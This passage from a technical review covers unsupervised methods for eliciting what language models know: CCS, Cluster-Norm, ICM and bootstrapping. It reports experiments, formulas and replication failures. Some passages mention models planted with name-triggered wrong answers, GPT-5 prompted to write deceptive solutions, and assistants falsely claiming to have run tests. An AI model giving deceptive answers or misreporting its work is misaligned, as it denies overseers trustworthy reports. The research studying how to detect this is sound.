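The banana probe is right on half of the questions by chance, and its loss is as low as the truth probe's. Farquhar and colleagues also proved a version of this result for imperfect probes. Given any probe, they can produce any set of answers without changing the loss by replacing the probability p with 1 − p on the questions they choose. To prove this, they had to correct the confidence loss, which originally rewarded probabilities near 0 but not near 1.

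The theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training finds them. A linear probe also cannot follow every rule, because it can only read what lies along a direction in the activations. A direction that registered only bananas would score both versions of a banana question alike, giving probabilities of (1, 1) and a loss of 2. For the banana probe to work, the model has to represent a combination of whether the text mentions a banana and whether it ends in "Yes". *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) cites evidence that models do represent such combinations. Subtracting the averages does not remove them, because a combination that raises the "Yes" score for banana questions and lowers it for the others leaves the overall average unchanged.

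### Inserted words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues then tested whether real probes go wrong in this way. They used the task of classifying movie reviews as positive or negative, and randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. For each set-up they trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values.

On the ordinary prompts, CCS classified the reviews well using activations from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. With the added words, accuracy fell to chance, about 50%. Many of the probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by whether they ended in "Banana" or "Shed", and the top principal component did much the same. A supervised probe still classified the reviews correctly, so the activations did contain the sentiment, but the unsupervised methods had picked up a more prominent feature.

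Real datasets rarely contain anything so artificial, so the team tried a more natural distraction. Each prompt introduced Alice, an expert on movie reviews whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of a review. The team chose her opinions at random, then asked the model for its own. The unsupervised methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, the team had to state Alice's opinion several times to get a similar result.

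These probes may not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same results by checking whether Alice's word matches the one at the end of the prompt. Another of their experiments avoids this problem because Alice never gives an opinion on the text in question. In the prompt's worked examples, she dislikes capitalism and deliberately mislabels any text about a company. Nearly half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla then gave the wrong topic for company texts but stayed accurate on others. However, the top principal component was much less affected, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three other models. The evidence that CCS picks up an unstated viewpoint is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it picks up an inserted word.

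### Why prominent features win

Laurito and colleagues show why the CCS loss favours whatever differs most between the two versions of a question. Let a and b be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" versions along some direction. Subtracting the averages makes both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(a − b) = E[a²] + E[b²] − 2E[ab]

where E is the average over all questions. The squared terms are large when scores lie far from zero, which makes the probabilities confident. The final term adds to the variance when a and b have opposite signs, which makes the probabilities consistent. A direction with high variance therefore tends to have a low CCS loss, whatever it represents.

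This explains why the top principal component, which uses no consistency loss, came within about a point of CCS in the original experiments. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) tested the two parts of the loss separately on Llama 2 7B, using five datasets where CCS works well. Probes trained on the confidence loss alone reached 81% to 100% accuracy, while those trained on the consistency loss alone reached 60% to 70%. The consistency loss, which expresses the negation rule that motivated the method, therefore contributes less than the confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues added to avoid a trivial solution.

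The consistency loss does badly alone because it can favour directions along which the activations hardly vary. Along these directions, all the probabilities are close to 0.5, so the two in each pair add up to about one without representing anything. Schouten and Bloem argue that consistency should be measured relative to how much the activations vary. One version of their method finds the unit-length direction that minimises the sum of a × b over all pairs. Standard linear algebra solves this exactly, with no random starting values. The solution matches CCS where CCS is reliable, and falls between CCS's best and worst runs elsewhere.

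Schouten and Bloem's method also ranks all the other directions by how strongly they contrast the pairs, which can reveal a flawed dataset. On COPA, a set of questions about which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third, CCS does little better than chance, and two directions stand out. Schouten and Bloem had to read the examples with the most extreme scores to interpret the strongest direction, which apparently separates pleasant events from unpleasant ones. They needed reference answers to identify the second strongest as truth-like. It predicted the right answer 70% of the time, slightly more often than the best of 30 CCS probes.

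CCS has performed modestly on other tasks. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the 2025 paper that introduced internal coherence maximization, used CCS as a comparison and reports accuracies of 67% on solutions to school mathematics problems and 63% on questions that invite common misconceptions. On Alpaca, where the task is to pick the better of two assistant answers, CCS reached only 53%. All three figures are for the best layer and the better sign on each dataset. The Alpaca result suggests that even a usable truth direction may be of little help in predicting which answer people would call good.

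### Removing distractions before the search

If a prominent feature unrelated to truth is causing the problem, researchers can try to remove it first. Laurito and colleagues do this with a method called Cluster-Norm. They average the two activations in each contrast pair, which should cancel the difference between true and false but keep anything the two versions share, such as the word "Banana". They then use a clustering program to group these pair averages by similarity. Within each group, rather than across the whole dataset, they subtract the average activations, and then run CCS as usual.

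The prompts with "banana" inserted and those with "shed" inserted fall into separate groups. Within each group the inserted word is the same, so its combination with the answer word produces a constant shift, which subtraction removes. On the altered movie reviews, the average accuracy of CCS on Mistral 7B rose from 53% to 77%, and the accuracy of the top principal component rose from 51% to 81%. A supervised probe reached 94%. On the prompts with Alice's stated opinion, CCS improved from 56% to 77%, but the top principal component barely changed, from 68% to 69%.

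These large improvements required no labels and no description of the distraction. But the distraction has to divide the data into groups that the program can detect, and the averages must contain no information about truth, which Laurito and colleagues say needs further study. They also found Alice's opinion less distracting than Farquhar and colleagues had. On Mistral 7B, most ordinary CCS probes fell to chance accuracy, but only a few tracked her opinion.

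Cluster-Norm does not help when the wording of a prompt changes the truth-like feature itself. Farquhar and colleagues had found that accuracy on some questions improved if the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. Laurito and colleagues found the same on a set of common claims. Adding the professor to a plain prompt raised the accuracy of ordinary CCS from 66% to 76% and that of Cluster-Norm from 65% to 76%. If CCS detected the model's own knowledge, mentioning the professor should make no difference. The probe may be detecting what the model would expect a particular speaker to say, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one speaker's prompt over another's.

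### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes can recover the truth when a model's answers are wrong. They trained 96 models, one for each pairing of eight base models with 12 datasets, to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. In Bob's addition problems, for example, they trained the model to accept a sum if its first digit was one too high. Because the researchers had planted this behaviour, they knew both the true answer and the answer the model had learned to give.

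They trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. They then converted this into the share of a performance gap that the probe recovered:

recovered share = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor, an AUROC of 0.53 on average, came from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers. The ceiling, 0.87, came from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. CCS recovered 54% of the gap between them, reaching an AUROC of about 0.71. The best supervised method recovered 75%, reaching about 0.79.

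Some supervised probes worked well for Alice but reproduced Bob's errors when the name changed to Bob, especially in later layers. CCS rarely did this, and its accuracy on Alice's easy questions was a good predictor of its accuracy on Bob's hard ones. So in these models it tended to find a feature that did not depend on whose answer the model was about to give. These results are the strongest experimental evidence against the worry that CCS will simply pick up some character's opinion.

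But the result depended on carefully chosen training data. When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on all the questions, including Bob's, the recovered share fell from 54% to 15%, even though a method that uses no labels should not need easy or trustworthy questions. They concluded that CCS gained nothing directly from being unsupervised. Prompt wording also mattered. On Mistral 7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap with a single prompt format and none of it with a mixture of ten or more. Ending every prompt with the same question about whether the statement was factually correct raised recovery back to 52%. Throughout, the team used labelled examples to set the sign.

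### Whether more constraints would help

CCS uses only the rule about negation, so one possible fix is to add more rules. For example, "A and B" is true only if A and B are both true. The banana probe breaks this rule. It answers yes to "Are bananas a fruit?" and no to "Are cats mammals?", so it should answer no to "Are bananas a fruit and are cats mammals?" But that question mentions bananas, so the probe answers yes. Other rules exclude fewer probes. Schouten and Bloem describe earlier work that required paraphrases to receive the same answer. The banana probe would usually satisfy this rule, because most paraphrases of a question about bananas still mention them.

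Logical rules alone cannot exclude a viewpoint that is coherent but false. There are 2²⁰ ways, just over a million, to label 20 logically independent claims true or false. All of them are logically consistent, but only one matches the facts. A model has no reason to represent most of these combinations, but it may well represent the ones that groups of people believe.

Burns disagrees with Farquhar and colleagues about how many candidates there are. Burns expects only a few, and estimates that one to three bits of information would be enough to pick the right one from two to eight candidates. Even 1,024 candidates would be manageable, since picking one takes only ten bits. Farquhar and colleagues think that a model trained on internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and that these beliefs will satisfy any consistency rule that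 knowledge satisfies. If so, a more elaborate method would avoid the banana probe but still find a character's opinion.

Burns also suggests using questions that people cannot answer to separate a very capable model's view from a typical person's. The human view should be undecided on these questions, with a probability near 0.5, while the model's own view should be confident. This would help if those were the only two candidate views, but a conspiracy theorist's view would also be confident on questions that nobody can answer.

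Extra constraints therefore solve only part of the problem. They can exclude features that do not behave like beliefs, and Cluster-Norm can remove some distractions that logical constraints would not, but neither identifies which of several coherent sets of beliefs is true. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) stress-tested CCS and several other methods and found that none performed reliably.

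Choosing between sets of beliefs requires cases where they disagree. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out more generally that a truth probe fitted only on compliant examples cannot distinguish truth from the answer the model is supposed to give, and that testing it on more such examples does not expose the confusion. In the experiment with Alice's stated opinions, the informative cases are the reviews she misjudges, and someone has to read them to know that she is wrong.

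## Letting a model label its own data: internal coherence maximization

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) goes wrong mainly because so many features obey its rule about negation. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) keeps simple logical rules but adds a second requirement: a base model must be able to predict each label from the others. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses ICM to label a dataset without human verdicts, then trains a model on those labels as if they were human labels. CCS reads a model's activations, whereas ICM needs only the probabilities the model gives to words.

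### The score

Researchers first turn the task into claims that can be true or false, such as "this solution to the problem is correct" or "answer A is more helpful and harmless than answer B". To measure how predictable a claim's label is, they prompt a base model with the other claims and their current labels, followed by the claim in question, and record the probability the model assigns to its label. Base models continue patterns, so if the listed labels separate correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the model can distinguish them, it should assign a higher probability to a label that fits the pattern.

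The predictability of a labelled dataset D is the sum

P(D) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

where pᵢ is the probability of label i given all the other labelled claims. The full score is

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

where I(D) is the number of inconsistencies and α sets how much predictability counts against them.

Suppose a dataset has two questions, "What is 2 + 2?" with the candidate answers 4 and 5, and "What is 3 + 4?" with the candidates 7 and 8. The logical rule is that two different answers to the same question cannot both be true. The table uses α = 1, natural logarithms and invented probabilities.

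| Labelling | Probability of each label | α · P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 7 true, 5 and 8 false | 0.9 | 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| 4 and 8 true, 5 and 7 false | 0.5 | 4 × ln 0.5 = −2.77 | 0 | −2.77 |
| All four true | 0.95 | 4 × ln 0.95 = −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |

The first two labellings both obey the rule, but they differ in predictability because the model has learned no pattern that makes 4 and 8 correct but not 7. Calling everything true is the most predictable labelling, since any model can continue a run of the same word. It loses because it contains two contradictory pairs, and the formula counts each pair twice, once in each order.

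This ranking depends on α. With the same probabilities, the all-true labelling scores higher than the correct one once α exceeds about 18.5. The team started with α = 50 and sometimes lowered it to 30 or 20, so the penalty would be too weak in this example at any of these values. The search would then have to rely on a separate step that repairs contradictions.

Unlike the CCS loss, the ICM score can change when every label flips, because the prompts use the words "true" and "false" and a base model has learned how people use them. In one test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the team started the search from labels that were all wrong, and final accuracy fell only moderately. The wording therefore has a large influence on whether the final labels are right or reversed. It also specifies the concept to look for, so on the scale of human input ICM uses a named concept as well as a logical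 constraint.

### The search

A dataset of 100 claims has 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, about 10³⁰, so no program can score them all. ICM builds up a good labelling step by step:

1. The program picks eight claims, labels them at random and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another claim and gives it whichever label the model finds more probable, given the labels so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, the program tries the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and keeps the one with the highest score.
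4. It compares the new score with the old one, decides whether to accept the change, and returns to step 2.

The program always accepts a change that raises U. If a change lowers U by an amount that makes the difference Δ negative, the program accepts it with probability e^(Δ/T), where T is a temperature that falls from 10 towards 0.01 during the search. This technique is called simulated annealing. A change that lowers U by 2 has an 82% chance of acceptance at T = 10, a 14% chance at T = 1, and practically none at T = 0.01. Accepting these changes early in the search helps because the first eight labels are random, and a stricter rule could preserve their mistakes.

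### Results on four tasks

The team tested both this method and CCS on three main tasks: judging solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and picking the better of two assistant answers (Alpaca). Each of these had between 2,000 and 2,600 training examples. A fourth task showed the model two blog posts and asked which one a man was more likely to have written.

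The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models on new examples after they had learned from each set of labels. For the last column, GPT-4o labelled each example ten times and the team used the majority label.

| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

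Models trained on ICM's labels scored within about a point of models trained on the reference labels on three tasks, and scored higher on Alpaca. Alpaca's reference labels are human preferences, so the 68% score there measures agreement with people, not correctness. The model apparently predicted human labels slightly better after learning from its own labels than after learning from noisy human ones.

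The gender task, which involved guessing a blogger's gender, was meant to show what happens when a model is better than people at a task. Five hired annotators, all native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience, reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for the model. Each blogger's gender was known, so researchers could check the answers without relying on the annotators.

### A preference for poems about the sun

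ICM fails when nothing points the base model to the intended concept. In one test, the labels were meant to reflect one person's arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, and ICM labelled pairs of poems no better than chance. Nothing in the unlabelled pairs indicates that the sun matters, and the model can predict labels based on many other criteria, such as quality, at least as well.

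This failure limits what we can conclude from the Alpaca result. ICM did well on Alpaca because people write a lot about what makes an answer helpful, so the base model already has a usable concept of helpfulness. If a developer's idea of helpfulness differed from the common one, ICM's labels would still follow the common one. Wen and colleagues accept that the method gives limited control over the resulting model and that people must still provide a task description or a list of principles. They suggest that ICM could label which of two answers better follows a written principle, while people check that the model interprets the principle as intended.

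Long inputs are another limitation, because the prompt has to hold many labelled examples at once.

### Assistants trained without human labels

The team also tried ICM on data that Anthropic had used to train a commercial assistant, Claude 3.5 Haiku. ICM labelled 6,000 of the nearly 400,000 comparisons. The team trained a reward model on those 6,000, used it to label the rest, and then trained a final reward model on the whole set. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 72.2% for a model trained on the human labels.

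They then used reinforcement learning to train two assistants, one with the reward model trained without human labels and one with the human-supervised reward model. A reward model used to develop Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the first assistant higher in 60% of comparisons. Both assistants did far worse than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer and won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant. Because a reward model judged the comparisons, the 60% result shows that the first assistant did better by Anthropic's existing standard, but not that people would prefer it.

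A later version of the work used a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, and the advantage disappeared. On average, the assistant trained without human labels matched the one trained with them, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. A reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons labelled by ICM beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6%, but lost on average to one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult test sets, most reward models scored close to chance, while the one with 5,000 human labels reached 66%, so it had evidently learned something from those labels that it could not have learned from its own predictions.

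Production data is too long for the original algorithm, so the team designed a variant. It starts from the model's own labels instead of random ones and splits the data into parts. For each part, it trains a copy of the model on the other parts and uses that copy to relabel the part. If labels contradict each other, it keeps the most confident one and changes the others to fit. It then repeats the process. The variant uses no annealing and amounts to repeatedly training a model on its own corrected predictions.

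### How much simpler methods recover

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) tests which components of ICM matter. It measures each simpler method by how much it closes the gap between an unaided base model and one given reference labels.

The simplest method puts a few examples with random labels in the prompt. Even wrongly labelled examples show a base model what the task is about and what form the answer should take. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought the model within a point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. On GSM8K, four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 points, to 61%, while correct labels raised it to 68%.

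In bootstrapping, the researchers have the model label some examples unaided, then put eight of those predictions into a prompt to label a fresh batch, and use the new predictions in longer prompts. Their best simple method also enforces logical consistency after each round. For instance, if two solutions to a problem give different numbers, the method labels the one the model is more confident in as true and the other as false.

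| Method | Share of gap recovered by prompting | Share recovered by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Neither method searches for the most predictable set of labels. Fine-tuning a model on its own unaided predictions, after making them consistent, nearly matched reference labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping and consistency are the most useful parts of ICM. Wen and colleagues had attributed most of ICM's success to mutual predictability, because removing the consistency rule did only moderate harm on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, however, the search without that rule almost always gave every example the same label.

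The comparison is not entirely fair to ICM. The original prompts ended in a space, which makes Llama models' predictions worse because their tokens usually include the space before a word. Given "The capital of France is" with a space at the end, a model continued with a distance from Spain instead of "Paris". Shrivastava and colleagues removed the space for their own methods but had to compare them with the published ICM scores, which the space may have lowered.

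The flaw may also have made the original gains look larger. In the re-examination, the unaided model scored about 75% on the gender task, compared with about 65% in the original experiments, and the ceiling was 78% instead of 80%. If the new figures are right, the model was already much better than the human annotators before any elicitation, and ICM could gain only about three points instead of fifteen. Shrivastava and colleagues are not sure why the figures differ, but suspect the prompt format.

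### Reference answers in the TruthfulQA rule

The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem. Wen and colleagues say the consistency rule forbids labelling two different answers to the same question as correct. But according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule used in the experiments required two answers to a question to receive the same label if their reference labels matched, and opposite labels if they did not.

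One TruthfulQA question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host the national government. The answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the same reference label. A model may be unsure about Saint Petersburg but certain that Rome, a capital, is wrong. The rule requires all four answers to share a label, so rejecting Rome means rejecting all four. This reduces the possible labellings from 2⁴ = 16 to two. The answers also contradict each other, which makes "all true" look improbable and pushes the search towards the correct choice, "all false".

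So the method used information from the answer key on this benchmark, although it never saw an individual label. The leak probably does not explain the whole result, since accuracy fell only moderately when the team removed the consistency rule. But the 90.9% does not purely measure what a model can do without labels. GSM8K and Alpaca do not have this problem, because anyone can see without an answer key that two solutions give different numbers, or that A cannot be both better and worse than B.

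### Failed reproductions and cost

Shrivastava and colleagues also ran the original code, after confirming the settings with its developers. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the program had finished a batch of 256 examples. On the gender task, it reached 65%, then drifted down to 60%. Other researchers told them they had seen similar problems. Stopping at the peak would have given good labels, but finding the peak requires reference answers, which an unsupervised method is not supposed to have.

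Cost makes this harder to investigate. The original experiments needed only two to four search steps per example, but each step has to recompute the predictability of every label assigned so far. If the labelled set grows to n examples, the average step involves about n/2 runs of the model, so the total is at least

n × n/2 = n²/2

This is about 33,000 runs for 256 examples and 450 million for 30,000. With a 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end processors, labelling 256 examples took hours. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, and the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of examples.

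### Larger training sets

Unsupervised methods can match training on reference labels more easily when there are few labels. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labelled examples as the original experiments used. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, models trained on reference labels gained about 10 points. The unsupervised methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. Some collapsed to between 50% and 55%, close to guessing, within one or two passes through the data. Keeping the labels fixed from the start prevented the collapse, but the extra data still brought no improvement.

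They did not test ICM itself at this size, so it might do better. But their explanation, which would also apply to ICM, is that a model mainly learns from a small training set which of its existing abilities to use, while it also learns new things from a large one, and its own labels contain nothing new. The results for the Claude 4 Sonnet reward models fit this explanation, since human labels overtook ICM's once there were thousands of them.

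### What survives

The main finding still holds up: on ordinary tasks with a small training set, a base model can produce labels almost as useful as the reference labels without human verdicts on individual examples. The case for ICM's particular search is much weaker. In the online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher who mentored the follow-up wrote that it had left them more sceptical that mutual predictability was "load-bearing". Someone else who replicated the work agreed that consistency, and words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" in the prompts, appeared to matter far more.

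Bootstrapping may get some of the benefit of mutual predictability without aiming for it, because each new label depends on earlier ones. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this connection by defining the coherence of a set of labels as the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each label given the ones before it. By the chain rule, this sum equals the log of the joint probability of the whole set. The paper proves that simple bootstrapping approximates sampling a set of labels from that joint distribution. ICM instead predicts each label from all the others, including later ones.

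The difference can matter, as an adaptation of Qiu and colleagues' sauce example shows. Suppose 10% of diners put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, 45% put mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, and 45% put mustard on burgers and vinegar on fries. Mustard with ketchup has a joint probability of 0.45, against 0.1 for mayonnaise on both, so it is more coherent by Qiu and colleagues' definition. But mayonnaise on one food predicts mayonnaise on the other with certainty, while mustard predicts ketchup only half the time, so mayonnaise scores higher on ICM's measure. That measure can favour a rare pattern whose parts imply each other, which helps explain why ICM tends so strongly to label everything "true".

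Qiu and colleagues argue that the supervision in all these methods comes from pretraining. They prove that a pretrained model gives the best worst-case accuracy guarantee of its type, but caution that this does not make coherence the best choice in practice. In their experiment, a one-billion-parameter model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 mathematics problems in light of its other answers. Average accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds. Taking the best round of each run would have given 46%, but again, nobody could identify that round without the correct answers. In early trials the model sometimes settled on a narrow set of poor answers, much as the Alpaca labels had collapsed.

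In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard mathematics problems, and deceptive ones meant to be wrong but convincing. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, too small to judge the mathematics itself, assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it read them one at a time. But the honest solutions helped it more in predicting other solutions on the same topic. Qiu and colleagues call these results preliminary, and GPT-5 was deceptive only because they had asked it to be.

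Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) found further evidence for coherence in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*. They used ICM to infer the opinions of particular groups, such as the people of a country or the supporters of a US political party. They then put the inferred labels in a prompt and had a model predict the group's answers to new questions. On surveys from many countries, the predictions were 71.7% accurate with ICM labels and 71.2% accurate with real survey answers in the prompt. On surveys of US political opinion, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%.

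Mahbub and colleagues also randomly altered the ICM labels, keeping the same number correct but making them fit together less well. Accuracy on both sets of surveys fell by about eight points. Wen and colleagues had found the same effect on their tasks. So labels whose mistakes follow a pattern can be more useful than labels whose mistakes are random. Neither comparison shows that ICM's search is the only way to get such labels, since bootstrapped labels also come from the model's own predictions.

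The collapse that Shrivastava and colleagues saw did not occur in these experiments, possibly because Mahbub and colleagues repeated the search from several random starts and kept the highest-scoring result, a choice that requires no reference answers. The gains were uneven, though. ICM's examples made one 7-billion-parameter model worse on three of four datasets. With the main model, predictions for Nigeria and Russia did not improve significantly, and those for Brazil got worse. Human answers helped more when they covered the questions where ICM's estimate of a group's view was least certain than when they covered the same number of arbitrary questions.

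### What the labels track

High accuracy does not show which concept a model used to produce its labels. The person who replicated the work tried to find out by asking the model to explain, every 100 calls, how it was labelling TruthfulQA. The model described one set as factually correct, scientifically supported, and nuanced or dependent on context (for example, "It depends on your current location"), and the other as myths, misconceptions and oversimplified claims (for example, "All lawyers are liars").

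The description mixes truth with tone. In TruthfulQA, true answers tend to be careful and false ones tend to exaggerate, so a model that sorted answers by how nuanced they sound would score well without checking any facts. The replicator took this as a sign that the benchmark is flawed. The description is only weak evidence about the method, because one person ran the test informally and a model's explanation of its labels may not match how it produced them. A better test would include blunt true statements and carefully qualified false ones.

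Coherence does not protect against this kind of substitution or, as with CCS, against a widely shared misconception. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore see no strong reason to expect their simple techniques to draw out knowledge that people lack, even from very powerful models. Their datasets also made the task easier, because they had roughly equal numbers of true and false claims, a definite answer to every question, and no common feature more prominent than the truth. Canavan and colleagues later removed these advantages. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, applied ICM to moral judgements, where it is less clear what a correct label would be.

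## When another feature is more prominent than the intended one

The experiment with "Banana" and "Shed" showed that a model's activations can contain a feature that an unsupervised method fails to find. Which feature the method finds depends on salience, which is how prominent a feature is in the model's representation of a particular set of texts.

### What makes a feature salient

Researchers have no agreed measure of salience. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of strong models trained on the faulty labels of weaker ones, tries measuring it by the accuracy of a linear probe trained on correct labels, but leaves a good definition as an open question. On a set of language tasks, these probes averaged 72%, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on the same labels. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the weaker models' labels, a new probe trained on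 the correct labels reached 78%. Training on a task can therefore make the task's concept more prominent even if some of the labels are wrong.

Probe accuracy alone does not determine what a search without labels will return, because it ignores everything else that varies in the data. Suppose that activations vary along two perpendicular directions. Truth moves a text by +1 or −1 along the first, and agreement with a professor moves it by +3 or −3 along the second. The two features are independent, and each divides the texts evenly. Along a direction at an angle φ to the agreement direction, the variance is

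9 cos²φ + sin²φ

This variance is largest, at 9, when φ is zero, so the top principal component is the agreement direction. A clustering program would also divide the texts by agreement, because that leaves a variance of 1 within each group, while dividing them by truth leaves 9. A supervised probe could read truth perfectly in this example, but neither of these methods uses truth labels, so both find agreement even if the researchers were looking for truth.

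Contrast-consistent search (CCS) has a similar weakness, since arbitrary features can satisfy its consistency rule. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) and bootstrapping favour the labels the model can predict most easily, which is why ICM failed on the poems about the sun. Farquhar and colleagues compare the problem to an earlier machine learning finding that programs apparently cannot identify the separate factors behind a dataset without some supervision.

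### The methods that Canavan and colleagues compared

Canavan and colleagues tested unsupervised methods under three difficulties: a feature more prominent than truth, training data with few or no examples of one kind, and questions without a definite answer. They had two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, judge claims without writing out reasoning first.

They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, training on an easy task with reliable labels in the hope that the result carries over to a harder one. Their easy task used statements that one number is larger than another.

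| Method | Labels used in training | How it scores a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt (baseline) | None | Compares the model's probabilities for the two possible answers |
| Prompt with random labels (baseline) | None | Does the same after a few randomly labelled examples |
| Bootstrapping | None | Does the same after examples the model labelled itself over several rounds |
| Random probe (baseline) | None | Reads a random direction in the activations |
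| CCS | None | Reads the direction with the lowest CCS loss |
| Top principal component | None | Reads the direction along which paired activations differ most |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Easy task | Reads a direction fitted to the easy labels |
| CCS with easy labels | Easy task | Reads a direction that balances the CCS loss on hard claims against errors on easy ones |
| Ensembles | None or easy task | Add up weighted scores from many random probes or principal components |

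Prompts and probes that used reference answers for the hard task served as upper bounds on performance. The other probes also got some help from reference answers, because the team probed the layer where CCS did best on ordinary mathematics problems and chose the sign of each fully unsupervised probe to maximise its score. They tested bootstrapping instead of ICM, and did not test any methods that fine-tune the model.

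### Agreement, politics and toxicity

The first experiments with prominent features used mathematics problems from GSM8K. The model saw one correct and one incorrect solution and had to identify the correct one. The researchers added an irrelevant feature to one of the two solutions, picked at random. In one version, the prompt included a statement that a professor had given the same answer as that solution. In another, the researchers added exclamation marks, question marks and full stops to the solution, and in a third they put it in the past or future tense.

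The professor's agreement lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the punctuation was altered, and within 2 when the tense was altered. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement is the most salient of these features to the model. This is plausible, but they inferred the order of salience from the same drops in accuracy it is meant to explain. Measuring salience independently, for example by the variance along each feature's direction, would be a stronger test.

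Cluster-Norm, which had reduced the influence of Alice's opinion on CCS, did not noticeably help with the professor's. This may be because Alice's opinion was always "positive" or "negative", which divides the prompts into two groups, while the professor gave a different number for each problem.

Two other datasets contained competing features that nobody had inserted. LIAR is a collection of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. In the version the team used, factual correctness and political leaning were uncorrelated. When the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than factual correctness, as intended. When the prompt was about factual correctness, the answers still matched political leaning better, except those from ensembles of principal components. An 8-billion-parameter model may not have learned many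 of the facts in these statements, which would also make truth less prominent.

Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, labelled for several kinds of incivility. The team asked whether each comment was sexually explicit. For every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method except bootstrapping, the answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, they matched the labels for sexual explicitness.

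The only method that worked on LIAR failed on Civil Comments, and vice versa, so a developer could not have used the result on one dataset to choose the right method for the other. The prompts in these experiments all named the intended concept explicitly, which shows that a clear prompt does not guarantee that a method will find that concept.

### Why rare bad behaviour is the hard case

Developers often want to detect something uncommon, such as an assistant claiming to have run tests when it has not. An unlabelled collection of replies, like a labelled one, may contain hardly any cases. Deliberately collecting more requires somebody to recognise them, which brings back the human judgement the method was meant to avoid.

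Rarity also makes a feature less salient. If every claim in the dataset is true, every "Yes" version is true as well. When CCS and the principal-component method subtract the average of the "Yes" versions, they therefore remove truth along with the effect of the last word. More generally, let p be the share of true claims, and let truth contribute +1 or −1 to a "Yes" version's score. The variance left after subtraction is

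1 − (2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p)

This equals 1 when half the claims are true, about 0.04 when 99% are true, and 0 when all are true. In the 99% case, an irrelevant feature that divides the data evenly needs a fifth of truth's strength to have the same variance as truth.

Canavan and colleagues varied the balance of good and bad examples in the training data and tested whether each method ranked good examples above bad ones. On GSM8K, CCS and the top principal component did much worse when every training solution was correct, as this argument predicts. But they did at least as well as on balanced data when every training solution was incorrect, which surprised the researchers. The formula doesn't account for this difference, because it treats the two cases the same way. The model may represent some incorrect solutions as more wrong than others, which would leave some variation related to truth even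 when every label is the same.

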